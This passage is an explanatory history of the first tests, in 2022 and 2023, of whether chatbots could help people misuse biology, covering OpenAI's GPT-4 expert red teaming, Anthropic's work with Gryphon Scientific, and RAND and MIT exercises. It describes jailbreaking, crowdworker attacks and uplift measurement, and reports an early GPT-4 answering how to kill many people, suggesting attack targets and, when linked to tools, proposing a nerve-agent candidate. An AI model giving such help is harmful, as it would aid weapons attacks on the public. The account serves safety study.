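# The first tests of whether chatbots could help people misuse biology, 2022–2023

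## What was tested in 2022 and 2023, and what it means to have started a test

Between August 2022 and January 2024, a few organisations tested for the first time whether chatbots could help someone make or use a biological weapon. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked outside experts to probe its GPT-4 model before releasing it. Anthropic, another AI company, worked with Gryphon Scientific, a contractor in biosecurity (preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents). Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised a classroom exercise for students with no background in the life sciences. RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared teams that had a chatbot with teams that had only the internet.

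Some of the people involved were biodefense professionals, who had built careers assessing or countering biological weapons, often under government contract and usually before chatbots existed. Others worked at safety-motivated labs, which are AI developers that say they test to prevent severe harm from AI. Which group started the tests depends a good deal on what counts as starting one.

### Language models and the worry about biology

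A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window. A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards) describes how the company often trains a language model in two stages. First, it trains the model on a very large quantity of text from the internet until the model predicts well. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, people judge samples of the model's output, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

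Such a model learns virology from the many papers and textbooks on the internet, without anyone programming it in. A program that predicts the next word of a virology paper well can also produce a fluent answer to a question about virology, in plain terms if the user wants them, and then answer follow-up questions. It also produces false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A false answer reads as smoothly as a true one, which matters a good deal when the person asking is not an expert.

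This fluency, welcome in most subjects, raised a worry in the life sciences, where much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, the paper on the MIT exercise, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a tutor which brings expert knowledge to everyone also brings it to untrained people who mean harm. Lack of understanding has stopped attackers before. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, the final report on RAND's exercise, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo. They write that its botulinum toxin attack on the Tokyo subway failed because its members did not understand the bacterium.

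The worry came in a stronger and a weaker version. Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that certain steps towards causing harm with biology required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks, and that his company had studied whether models could fill in some of those steps. OpenAI was more concerned that a model could quickly gather information that is public but hard to find, and explain it in terms a non-expert would follow. Testing the stronger version requires questions whose answers only specialists know, while testing the weaker one requires comparing the model with a search engine and measuring the time taken with each.

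### The stages of a weapons effort

Making and using a biological weapon takes a series of steps, and help with one of them is of little use to someone who fails at another. The plain names below follow the five stages in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024).

| Stage | What it involves | OpenAI's term |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Deciding which biological agent would serve the purpose | Ideation |
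| Acquiring | Getting hold of the agent | Acquisition |
| Growing | Producing enough of it to cause harm | Magnification |
| Preparing | Putting it into a form fit for release | Formulation |
| Releasing | Exposing people to it | Release |

Other testers divided the process into different stages. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, divided the end of the process more finely, with separate questions on fitting the agent to a munition and on picking targets and times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a later study by Meta that used four stages: acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery. That list also covers chemical weapons, and it has no separate stage for choosing an agent. So when a developer reports that its test covered every stage, the meaning depends on which list it used.

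One alarming answer also proves little because, as Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) notes, causing harm often means combining many pieces of accurate information. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needs one correct answer at each of the five stages and a chatbot is right four times in five. If the errors are independent, all five answers will be right only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A real user could ask again or check elsewhere, but a model has to be reliable across the whole chain before it can guide a novice from start to finish.

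Information is also not enough by itself. OpenAI called it one "ingredient" among several, since an attacker would also need laboratory equipment and materials that export controls and licensing make difficult to get. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues. How much protection this gives is still disputed. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

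### Red teaming and uplift

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an attacker would. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, the US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a "red team" stood in for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for the United States. Computer security specialists also use it. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises that AI companies and others had called red teaming, and found no agreed definition.

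Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations whom OpenAI invited to try GPT-4 before its release, spent about ten hours with the model, according to *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (Gaulkin, 2023). RAND gave its teams seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, and then had specialists score their written plans. Both tests count as red teaming. Expert red teaming is the narrower practice of choosing testers, such as virologists, for their knowledge of the hazard rather than their skill with AI.

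Uplift is how much better or faster someone does a harmful task with a model than with other tools, such as a search engine. A chatbot may explain something dangerous correctly and still give no uplift, if the person would have found the same explanation online as quickly. Kahn was making this comparison when she told Gaulkin she was looking for anything that made GPT-4 "a lot more dangerous than, say, Google".

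Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. The tester randomly assigns people to two groups, gives both the same task, and has judges score the results. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and a chatbot. Without this comparison, a test can show what a model can produce, but not whether it made anyone more capable. Such comparisons were rare. When OpenAI published one in January 2024, the only earlier example it could cite was RAND's.

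### Crowdworkers before experts

By the end of 2022, AI companies had some practice at attacking their own models, but mostly to find harms other than the misuse of biology. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes how, by early that year, developers had been paying people to write test questions by hand. The paper's alternative was to have one language model write the questions and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, pick out another model's offensive replies.

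The largest exercise with human testers came from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers' instructions were to make a chatbot behave badly and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. The workers made 38,961 attacks, and some 80 per cent of them came from about 50 people. Reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks by subject, and the most common categories were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying.

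This worked reasonably well for insults, because anyone can recognise an insult. Even so, when other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, their agreement on which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair. The method did not work for technical subjects. Some workers had asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the replies, so they suggested asking outside organisations with relevant expertise to do the testing.

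Paying workers by the task was also a problem because it rewarded speed, and some workers reused one template over and over. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. A biology test needs slower, more careful work. Before anyone types a question, somebody has to decide which information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate it must be to matter. Anthropic estimated in July 2023 that experts in the subject and in language models would together need more than 100 hours with a model to find out what it could really do.

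OpenAI used outside experts to test DALL-E 2, its image generator, earlier in 2022, before the biology tests began, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). That August it widened the range of subjects, and the people it approached about GPT-4 included specialists in chemistry, nuclear risks and biological risks.

### The efforts in order

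RAND reported its exercise first in an interim paper, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), and then in a final report, which it announced in the newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). Meta's paper on its Llama 2 model, *Llama 2* (2023), also briefly mentions tests of whether the model could help produce weapons.

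| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI | Began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 |
| February 2023 | Gryphon Scientific | Began testing work with AI developers, Anthropic among them |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | Released GPT-4 with a system card covering the expert testing |
| June 2023 | MIT | Soice and colleagues published the classroom exercise |
| July 2023 | Meta | Reported tests of Llama 2 for help with weapons, including biological ones |
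| 25–26 July 2023 | Anthropic | Described its biology testing to the Senate, then to the public |
| 16 October 2023 | RAND | Published the interim report on its team exercise |
| 25 January 2024 | RAND | Announced the final report |
| 31 January 2024 | OpenAI | Published a comparison of 100 people with and without GPT-4 |

The list omits 2023 papers by Egan and colleagues and by Gopal and colleagues, which OpenAI cited when reviewing earlier work. The entries are also not independent of one another, because Gryphon wrote the questions for Anthropic, collaborated with RAND on its exercise, and wrote the tasks for OpenAI's comparison. Much of the evidence therefore reflects one firm's view of what a weapon-maker needs to know.

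### Five parts of starting a test

A different party can do each of the five things a test of this kind needs: have the idea, approach the others first, pay, give access to the model, and choose the questions. From here on, "initiation" means who did each of these things, taken separately.

Several people or organizations can each have a fair claim to having started the same test. In an invented example, a university virologist remarks in a lecture that someone ought to try chatbots on her subject. An AI company employee in the audience telephones a biodefense contractor. A charitable foundation pays the contractor's fees, the company provides access to an unreleased model, and the contractor's microbiologists write the questions. The virologist can fairly say that the test was her idea, the company that it contacted the contractor, and the contractor that it designed the test. A newspaper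 could accurately credit any of them, or the foundation, with starting it.

Some of the five facts are better evidence of initiative than others. Access is weak evidence because only the developer can give testers an unreleased model or a version without the usual safeguards. A developer will therefore be involved in every such test, no matter who pushed for it. The MIT exercise didn't need a developer's permission because the students used chatbots that were already available.

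Funding is more informative but harder to trace. Feffer and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they paid expert teams. Funders may also have their own motives. Some donors in this field are longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-run future and so to preventing catastrophes that could end or cripple it. A grant from one of them may reflect that concern more than any request from biodefense.

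According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI staff generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. An expert may therefore write every question on biology without having decided that biology should be tested. Outsiders can seldom check the questions, because a good set amounts to a guide to what an attacker needs to know. That makes it an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

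Casagrande told the Senate that Anthropic first approached Gryphon about testing its chatbot, Claude, and that Gryphon wrote the questions. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* also reported that Anthropic hired the firm. The origin of the idea is less clear. Ganguli and colleagues had suggested bringing in specialist organisations in September 2022, five months before Gryphon began, but their examples were bombs and methamphetamine. They made the suggestion in their paper's section on limitations, and it is weak evidence for where the idea of hiring a biodefense contractor came from.

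## Open-ended probing by experts: GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 started about six months before Gryphon began working with AI developers. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. The system card released with GPT-4 in March 2023 had about three pages on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Gaulkin that he could not think of another AI system whose developer had devoted whole paragraphs to such dangers.

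### How the testing worked

OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts, approaching people in 13 main fields, including fairness, law, education, chemistry, nuclear risks and "biorisk". The experts tested several versions of GPT-4. One, which OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, was trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards. Others had safeguards that the company was still developing for the public release.

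Tests of GPT-4-early are the better guide to what the model could tell someone, but an ordinary user would get answers more like those of the released version. OpenAI did not focus on the base model, which had not been fine-tuned, because the experts found it hard to use. Ahmad and colleagues later wrote that base models are less helpful and generally don't show everything a system can do.

OpenAI worked in rounds, starting with a guess about which areas were riskiest, having people test them, then changing the model and testing again. One tester, Paul Röttger, described the process to Smith (2023) in *'The risk surface is massive'*. Röttger ran the technology at Rewire, a company that detects toxic content online, and he asked the model for things like terrorist recruitment messages. He reported the harmful replies, OpenAI worked on the problem, and the model refused when he later tried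 the same request.

*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of the testers, gives the fullest account of their working conditions. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours with the model over several months, and OpenAI paid most of those interviewed about $100 an hour. If those figures held for 50 people, the testing took 500 to 2,000 hours in total and cost $50,000 to $200,000 in fees. An even split over 13 fields would give each roughly 40 to 150 hours, but OpenAI has not published the actual split, and biology may have received much more or much less. Anthropic later estimated that a single subject needs more than 100 hours of expert time.

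It is less clear how much direction the testers had. Ahmad and colleagues, describing OpenAI's general practice in 2024, write that the company often gives people open-ended instructions for exploratory work of this kind and lets them test as they choose. It usually asks them to record each request with the model's reply, the type of problem, a risk rating and the reason for it. The arrangements in 2022 may have been looser.

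Open-ended probing is good for finding unexpected problems but poor for measuring how often they occur, because each tester follows different hunches. OpenAI also built numerical tests to complement the experts' work, but the examples it gave were hate speech, advice on self-harm and illicit advice, and it reported no score for biology. The card reports that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests, but this figure covers forbidden content in general and does not show how much safer the model became on questions about pathogens.

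### Hours saved against a search engine

The testers tried to find out whether GPT-4 could supply the information someone would need to develop, acquire or disperse weapons. They chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. The research took less time with GPT-4, and OpenAI reported that in some cases it was several hours shorter with no loss of accuracy. This comparison was the main evidence for the company's concern that the model could quickly gather public but hard-to-find information.

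This comparison is the closest the exercise came to measuring uplift, but OpenAI published very little detail about it. OpenAI did not say how many questions or participants there were, which of the four kinds of weapon the questions covered, or who judged the accuracy. The order of work could also matter, because someone who has just researched a question with a search engine will put it to a chatbot more precisely and recognise the right answer sooner. Gaulkin, who interviewed the tester Lauren Kahn, wrote that there had been no rigorous comparison of GPT-4's speed with other methods. That is compatible with OpenAI's account if the comparison was informal, or if Kahn knew only about her own part of the work.

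A larger difficulty is that the testers were experts, while OpenAI judged that the model's information would be most useful to individuals and groups without formal scientific training. An expert can spot a wrong answer and move on, but a novice might follow it for weeks, so the hours experts saved may overstate the help a novice would get. They could also understate it, because a novice is slower with a search engine and has more time to save. OpenAI's January 2024 experiment, which included students, found at most a mild uplift.

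The testers reported other kinds of help besides speed. GPT-4 gave general information on the usual routes to a weapon, including past successful attempts. It suggested vulnerable public targets and described the security measures that normally protect dual-use materials. It also produced useful information about facilities, equipment and companies, including companies more likely than others to break American export rules.

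The testers also noted that the model could criticise a user's own plan for acquiring materials, which is a different sort of help from finding facts faster. Such criticism is useful only if it is correct, but it can identify flaws that someone using a search engine would have to work out from pages other people have written.

Many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use or impractical, or contained factual errors that OpenAI thought could sabotage or delay an attacker. Longer answers had more errors. GPT-4 was especially likely to give a vague or wrong answer when asked for multi-step instructions for making a radiological device or a biochemical compound. A weapon-maker would most need this kind of answer, and every step in it would have to work. The wrong answers often looked persuasive.

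OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 is not sufficient on its own for proliferation, its term for attempts to develop or acquire such weapons. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests on existing knowledge of the equipment, materials and licences a weapons effort requires. The testing did not establish it, because nobody tried to make anything. OpenAI also said that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose.

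Burden, who was not a tester, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such weapons, but he worried about the time a model could save. Kahn told Murgia that she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to" when she looked at cyberattacks on military systems. But she told Gaulkin that, overall, she did not find the model "that scary" and thought malicious people would treat it as one more tool.

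### Andrew White's nerve agent

OpenAI paid Andrew White, a chemical engineer, to try to make GPT-4 "do something bad", according to the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here*. Murgia reported that White had used the model to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. After he had connected it to sources including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it had found a place that could make the compound. Yet a month before Murgia's report, OpenAI had written in the system card that the testers could not get the model "to engineer new biochemical substances".

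Another part of the card explains much of the conflict. It describes a chemistry test in which a tester, whom OpenAI does not name, linked GPT-4 to five tools, including a search of the scientific literature, a check on whether a compound was for sale, and a program that proposes workable changes to a molecule. The tester began with a harmless leukaemia drug and asked for a similar, unpatented compound that a supplier could provide. GPT-4 chose which tool to use next and interpreted the results, while the chemistry program produced the changes to the molecule.

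White was very probably this tester, since the tools he described to Murgia resemble those in the card and OpenAI says its tester was a university researcher. If so, both statements can be true, because GPT-4 failed to design new substances by itself but proposed new candidates when it operated specialist software. OpenAI acknowledged that someone could repeat the process in its example to find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

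The two statements also set different standards. Suggesting a compound only requires writing down a structure. Finding out whether the compound is stable, whether it is as toxic as expected and whether anyone can make it takes laboratory work, and neither White nor OpenAI reported any. Murgia's article opens by describing an entirely new nerve agent, but later describes a compound that "could act as a chemical weapon". The second, weaker description is the safer reading. OpenAI's word "biochemical" adds some confusion, because nerve agents are synthetic chemicals and the company may have meant something else, such as toxins.

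The tester described in the system card then ordered one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew it was dealing with a researcher or had made a mistake, and said the question needed further investigation with other suppliers and in other countries. One order, in a test that began from a leukaemia drug, is little evidence of how well suppliers control dangerous chemicals.

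White's test showed that testing a chatbot alone can understate what a user could do with it. Several testers told Murgia that they worried about connecting language models to outside sources and services, and OpenAI launched such connections for ChatGPT in the same month as GPT-4. Gaulkin could not establish whether any of the testers had been able to try those add-ons.

### The evidence on biology

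White's results do not apply to biology. He worked with small molecules, which chemists can write as a short line of text, look up in a database and often order from a catalogue. A pathogen is a living thing or a virus that somebody has to obtain, keep viable and grow, and a program that finds a purchasable compound similar to a drug does none of this.

The system card contains very little about biology. Its clearest finding is a single sentence reporting that the model could identify mutations that alter pathogenicity, a microbe's capacity to cause disease. It is unclear from this sentence whether GPT-4 recalled mutations from published papers or proposed new ones. Recalling them would mostly save a user some reading, whereas correctly predicting new ones would be far more serious because the information would not exist anywhere else. OpenAI did not say how many attempts were made, whether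 anyone had checked the answers, or how.

A second finding, which may partly concern biology, is that GPT-4 "readily re-engineered" some biochemical compounds already described online, including some that could harm individuals or whole populations. The card does not define "re-engineered" or specify the kind of compounds, so they could have been toxins from living things or ordinary chemicals. Its only example on biology shows the released model naming a public database of genetic sequences, an answer OpenAI said was not specific enough to recreate anything dangerous.

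The reported findings cover only some of the five stages of a weapons effort. The model's comments on acquisition plans concern the acquiring stage, and its suggestions of targets concern release, but OpenAI reported both for weapons in general. It reported nothing on growing a pathogen or preparing it for use. Yong-Bee Lim, a biosecurity specialist at the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, also told Gaulkin that the model did not seem to provide the scientific steps between acquiring material and then developing, optimising and distributing an agent. The testers may have asked about those steps and got nothing useful, or they may never have asked. OpenAI may also have left the answers out.

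The same system card covers other subjects in much more detail. It says that OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit concerned with AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI listed some of ARC's tasks and explained that ARC had neither the final model nor the ability to fine-tune the versions it did have. For computer security, OpenAI said that it had contracted outside specialists and described where the model fell short. For biology, it named no organisation and listed no tasks. OpenAI may have left out the tasks to avoid publishing dangerous details, but that concern would hardly have prevented it from saying that a biosecurity organisation had taken part.

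### Who the testers were

OpenAI thanked 41 testers by name but did not say what any of them had tested. Murgia listed the jobs of 14 of them, none of whom was a biologist. They included a computational chemist, an English teacher, a Kenyan lawyer, a labour economist and several AI researchers. Heather Frase, whose background was in testing major defence systems, examined whether the model could help with crime, according to her employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

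Two of the other 27 had careers that fit the weapons fields. Dan Kaszeta served in the US Army's Chemical Corps and later worked on defence against chemical, biological and radiological attack at the White House and the Secret Service. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, had published research on ways to verify that a country is dismantling real warheads. Gaulkin reported that the testers included experts in chemical weapons and nuclear warhead verification, descriptions that fit these two men. He did not mention an expert in biological weapons.

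| Field | Named testers who fit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and chemical weapons | Andrew White, Dan Kaszeta | White's own account; Kaszeta's career |
| Nuclear weapons | Jake Hecla | Career |
| Military use of AI and the risk of conflict | Lauren Kahn | Her own account |
| Crime | Heather Frase | Her employer's account |
| Medicine | George Shih, Yifan Peng | Careers |
| Biological weapons | Nobody clearly; Kaszeta in part | Career |

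Kaszeta is the closest to a biodefense professional on the list. He is best known for his writing on nerve agents, but his government work also covered biological attack. He may have asked GPT-4 about biology, though there is no public account of it. Shih, a radiologist, and Peng, who works on language processing for medicine, knew the life sciences from the clinical side.

None of the 41 named testers is known to have spent a career mainly in biosecurity, but someone with that background may still have taken part. Some of the 41 have left little public record of what they did for OpenAI. The company also engaged more than 50 experts, so at least ten are unnamed. Some of those might be the ARC staff and the contracted security specialists. A biosecurity specialist with government clients might well have asked not to be named.

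Many of the testers had professional ties to one another, perhaps because OpenAI asked people it knew and those people brought in colleagues. At least five testers were at Carnegie Mellon University and four at the Universitat Politècnica de València. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, and two other testers, Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika, were his close collaborators. Andrew Lohn was at CSET with Frase and had earlier worked at RAND, where another tester, Gavin Hartnett, was a researcher.

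OpenAI separately thanked 14 people for comments on drafts of the card, and this group included someone with experience in biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had previously worked at the Center for Biosecurity in Baltimore and had been the founding director of CSET. The other readers included Andrew Reddie, who studies security at Berkeley, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, and Haydn Belfield of the Cambridge centre where Burden works. Reviewers usually comment on a draft after the testing, though, so Matheny's inclusion does not show that he suggested biology as a subject.

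### How OpenAI found them

The testers who have described their recruitment all say that OpenAI approached them. Röttger told Smith that the company contacted him in the autumn of 2022, and Kahn was also invited. Nathan Labenz got access as a customer, as he told his podcast co-host, Erik Torenberg, in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. His company, Waymark, makes software for producing video advertisements. It was paying OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a month for access to its models and help using them, and Labenz had been sending OpenAI a lot of feedback. In late August 2022 he heard that customers would be able to preview a new model, and he then received an email giving him access.

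Labenz tested the model full-time for two months, far longer than the 10 to 40 hours that Murgia reported, and joined the red team during this period. He found that the early model would do almost anything he asked. When he and others asked how to kill as many people as possible, it answered. He had followed the debate about dangerous AI for 15 years, and one of his aims was to learn whether a system this capable could get out of control.

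Labenz replayed conversations he had had with a doctor, a dentist and an immigration lawyer, and compared the model's advice with what the professionals had told him. The model did very well. He said the hard part was finding subjects on which he could reliably judge the answers, since the model made things up and an outsider to the subject would struggle to notice. He had no comparable way to check an answer about a virus, which shows why a company would want specialists for biology.

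OpenAI acknowledged biases in its recruitment. It chose people for their earlier research or experience, which favoured those with advanced degrees or time in industry, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Boru Gollo, the Kenyan lawyer, was the only tester from Africa, according to Murgia. OpenAI also thought its recruitment probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

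If OpenAI's recruitment favoured the concerns of academics and AI companies, biology was probably included because people in those groups were already worried about it, rather than because government biodefense offices or their contractors were. This evidence is indirect, since OpenAI was describing a bias across all 13 fields and did not say where its interest in biology came from.

### Who at OpenAI chose biology

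According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company's staff generally set the first priorities for testing because they know what a model can do. The paper lists the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power among the priorities for GPT-4. The natural sciences would include biological weapons, but also White's chemistry and much harmless science. Lama Ahmad, who co-wrote the paper, led the expert testing of GPT-4, so she was in a position to know how the priorities were chosen. However, the paper appeared two years after the testing and does not say who proposed them.

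The reasons OpenAI gave at the time do not explain the choice of biology very well. It said it had picked areas partly because language models had already shown risks there, and partly because users were becoming more interested in them. For the earlier risks, it cited a general survey of harms from language models and a study of models that write computer code, neither of which was a study of biological weapons.

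The section on weapons draws on a different field, that of treaties and trade controls. It takes its definitions from a US Commerce Department page about export licences and a NATO page about arms control, and it cites no research on biosecurity. It also uses that field's terms, such as proliferators, export restrictions and dual-use items. Someone from biodefense would more likely have organised the subject around what an attacker must do with a pathogen, as Gryphon later did for Anthropic.

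OpenAI credited Sarah Shoker, one of its research scientists, with the testing on non-proliferation and national security. She had joined the company in September 2021 after a postdoctoral fellowship in public policy, international relations and cybersecurity, according to The Org's *Sarah Shoker Ph D*, a profile on a website about company staff. Her training was therefore in neither biodefense nor the technical study of AI safety. She later led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, which studied the effect of advanced AI on international security, according to Lawfare's *Sarah Shoker*.

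Shoker was the first author of a 2023 workshop report, cited by Ahmad and colleagues, on confidence-building measures for AI, which are steps that rival countries can take to avoid misunderstanding each other. Her co-authors included three of the testers, Hecla, Lohn and Reddie. The report came out after GPT-4's release, and the testing may have brought some of them together. Still, the overlap suggests that OpenAI looked for weapons testers among scholars of international security, a group with more experts on nuclear arms than on microbes.

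Shoker ran this part of the testing. She could have proposed biology herself, or taken the idea from Ahmad or from Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger, who jointly led the work on the system card. Pressure from the company's board looks less likely. Labenz later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation focused on large global problems, that the board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Other board members may have known more.

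OpenAI approached the testers, paid them and supplied the model. The testers chose the questions for the comparison with search engines, within a subject that the company had set. The idea of including biology most likely came from OpenAI's staff too, though no named person has claimed it and no published document records the decision. There is no sign that a biodefense organisation asked for the test.

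OpenAI has since set up a standing network of expert testers to draw on as needed, replacing one-off selections before each major launch. A later job advertisement, OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, sought an expert in biological and chemical risks to lead this testing and help plan it. In 2022 the person in charge was a political scientist, and biological weapons were one of four kinds of weapon she had to cover.

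## Repeated questions set by a biodefense contractor: Gryphon Scientific and Anthropic's Claude

Anthropic concentrated on biology and, from February 2023, worked with people at Gryphon Scientific who had spent much of their careers on biological threats. Gryphon wrote a fixed list of questions and asked the model each one repeatedly. OpenAI's testers had shown what GPT-4 could produce, but repeating questions also lets testers measure how often a model is right.

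### Gryphon before chatbots

Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's founder, earned a doctorate in biology at MIT in 2001. From December 2002 to March 2003 he ran the biological analysis laboratory of the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, according to MIT News' *Proof of Iraqi weapons still elusive, U.N. inspector says*. He took part in more than 50 inspections and had earlier led a team that built detectors for biological agents at a Boston biotechnology firm, according to *Rocco Casagrande*, a biographical note on a website of recorded lectures. The inspectors visited breweries, among other places, because a site that makes beer might also make anthrax. They checked whether each brewery really produced beer, whether its equipment was set up for brewing, and whether it could contribute to a weapons programme.

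Gryphon was founded in 2005 and based in Takoma Park, Maryland, near Washington. Much of its work was for the federal government. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2015) lists some of the main projects. Gryphon and another contractor had assessed the risks of the site for a national animal disease laboratory. Gryphon had also helped develop federal guidance for companies that make DNA to order, and had developed ways to review the contents of the government's emergency medical stockpile and to decide whom to treat first after a nuclear attack.

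Gryphon's best-known study concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful or help it spread. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some of these experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The National Institutes of Health then gave Gryphon a $1.1 million contract to weigh the risks and benefits, and the firm produced a 1,001-page report, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon's team included 14 of its own staff and eight people from two subcontractors. They also interviewed 86 researchers, officials and people in industry (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016, *Additional Interview Data*).

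One part of that study closely resembled the later work on chatbots. Casagrande proposed to ask what hostile groups could already do with the agents described in the scientific literature, and what further abilities the new research would give them. He also planned to ask whether the need for tacit knowledge would prevent some groups from gaining those abilities. These questions apply the idea of uplift to a published experiment instead of a language model.

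Gryphon's researchers had also studied how quickly biotechnology spreads. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, they estimated that a new technique could become accessible to people with little skill or money less than 4.5 years after its discovery. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016), a web page to which the firm later added other publications, summarises the paper.

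Casagrande told the Senate that Gryphon's chatbot work used staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. The business grew quickly, and by October 2023 its clients for this work included three leading AI developers, the US government and the government of a G7 country, according to *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023). Margaret Rush, Gryphon's chief scientific officer, was presenting the firm to a research agency that serves American intelligence and inviting others to partner with Gryphon. Her slides are therefore partly an advertisement, though the clients could easily contradict the list if it were false.

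In April 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's specialists would join its government practice. Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* (2024) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms.

### How the test worked

The work on Claude took more than 150 hours over six months. If OpenAI had split its testing time evenly among subjects, biology would have received no more time than that.

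Gryphon and Anthropic first decided what would count as dangerous information. Gryphon then wrote a rubric of several dozen questions about developing and using a weapon, from the choice of an agent to its effect on the victims. Casagrande said the questions probed "critical knowledge gaps", meaning what an attacker would most need to know and be least likely to know already. This focus made the questions harder than a general biology exam, but also more dependent on Gryphon's view of where attackers get stuck.

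The experts used a secure interface that Anthropic had built for them, without the monitoring and enforcement tools it applied to the public service. But Anthropic wrote that the experts had to learn to "jailbreak" the model, which means getting it to respond to requests it was trained to refuse, so the version they tested must have had some safety training. A poor answer could come from that training or from a lack of knowledge, and neither Anthropic nor Casagrande explained how the testers distinguished the two.

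Gryphon asked each question at least ten times because a language model's answers vary. The model chooses each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce a correct reply in one conversation and an invented one in the next. If the rubric had 40 questions, for example, ten rounds would give 400 replies, few enough for specialists to read them all carefully in the time available.

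In a second test, Gryphon used versions of the models that, with the developers' help, simulated the performance of those from several months or a year earlier. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. Casagrande did not make clear whether he meant 10,000 times each or in total, but people could hardly have marked the answers by hand in either case. At one answer a minute, reading 10,000 answers would take about 167 hours, longer than the minimum Anthropic reported for the whole project. Thirteen questions asked 10,000 times each would give 130,000 answers, which would take more than 2,000 hours to read.

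A program probably marked the answers. Anthropic said it had developed quantitative evaluations during the project, and that one of its aims was to turn experts' knowledge into automated tests. It did not say how well the automatic marks agreed with the experts' own, or how it simulated an older model. It may have used smaller models, or copies saved earlier in training, which would not necessarily behave like the previous year's product.

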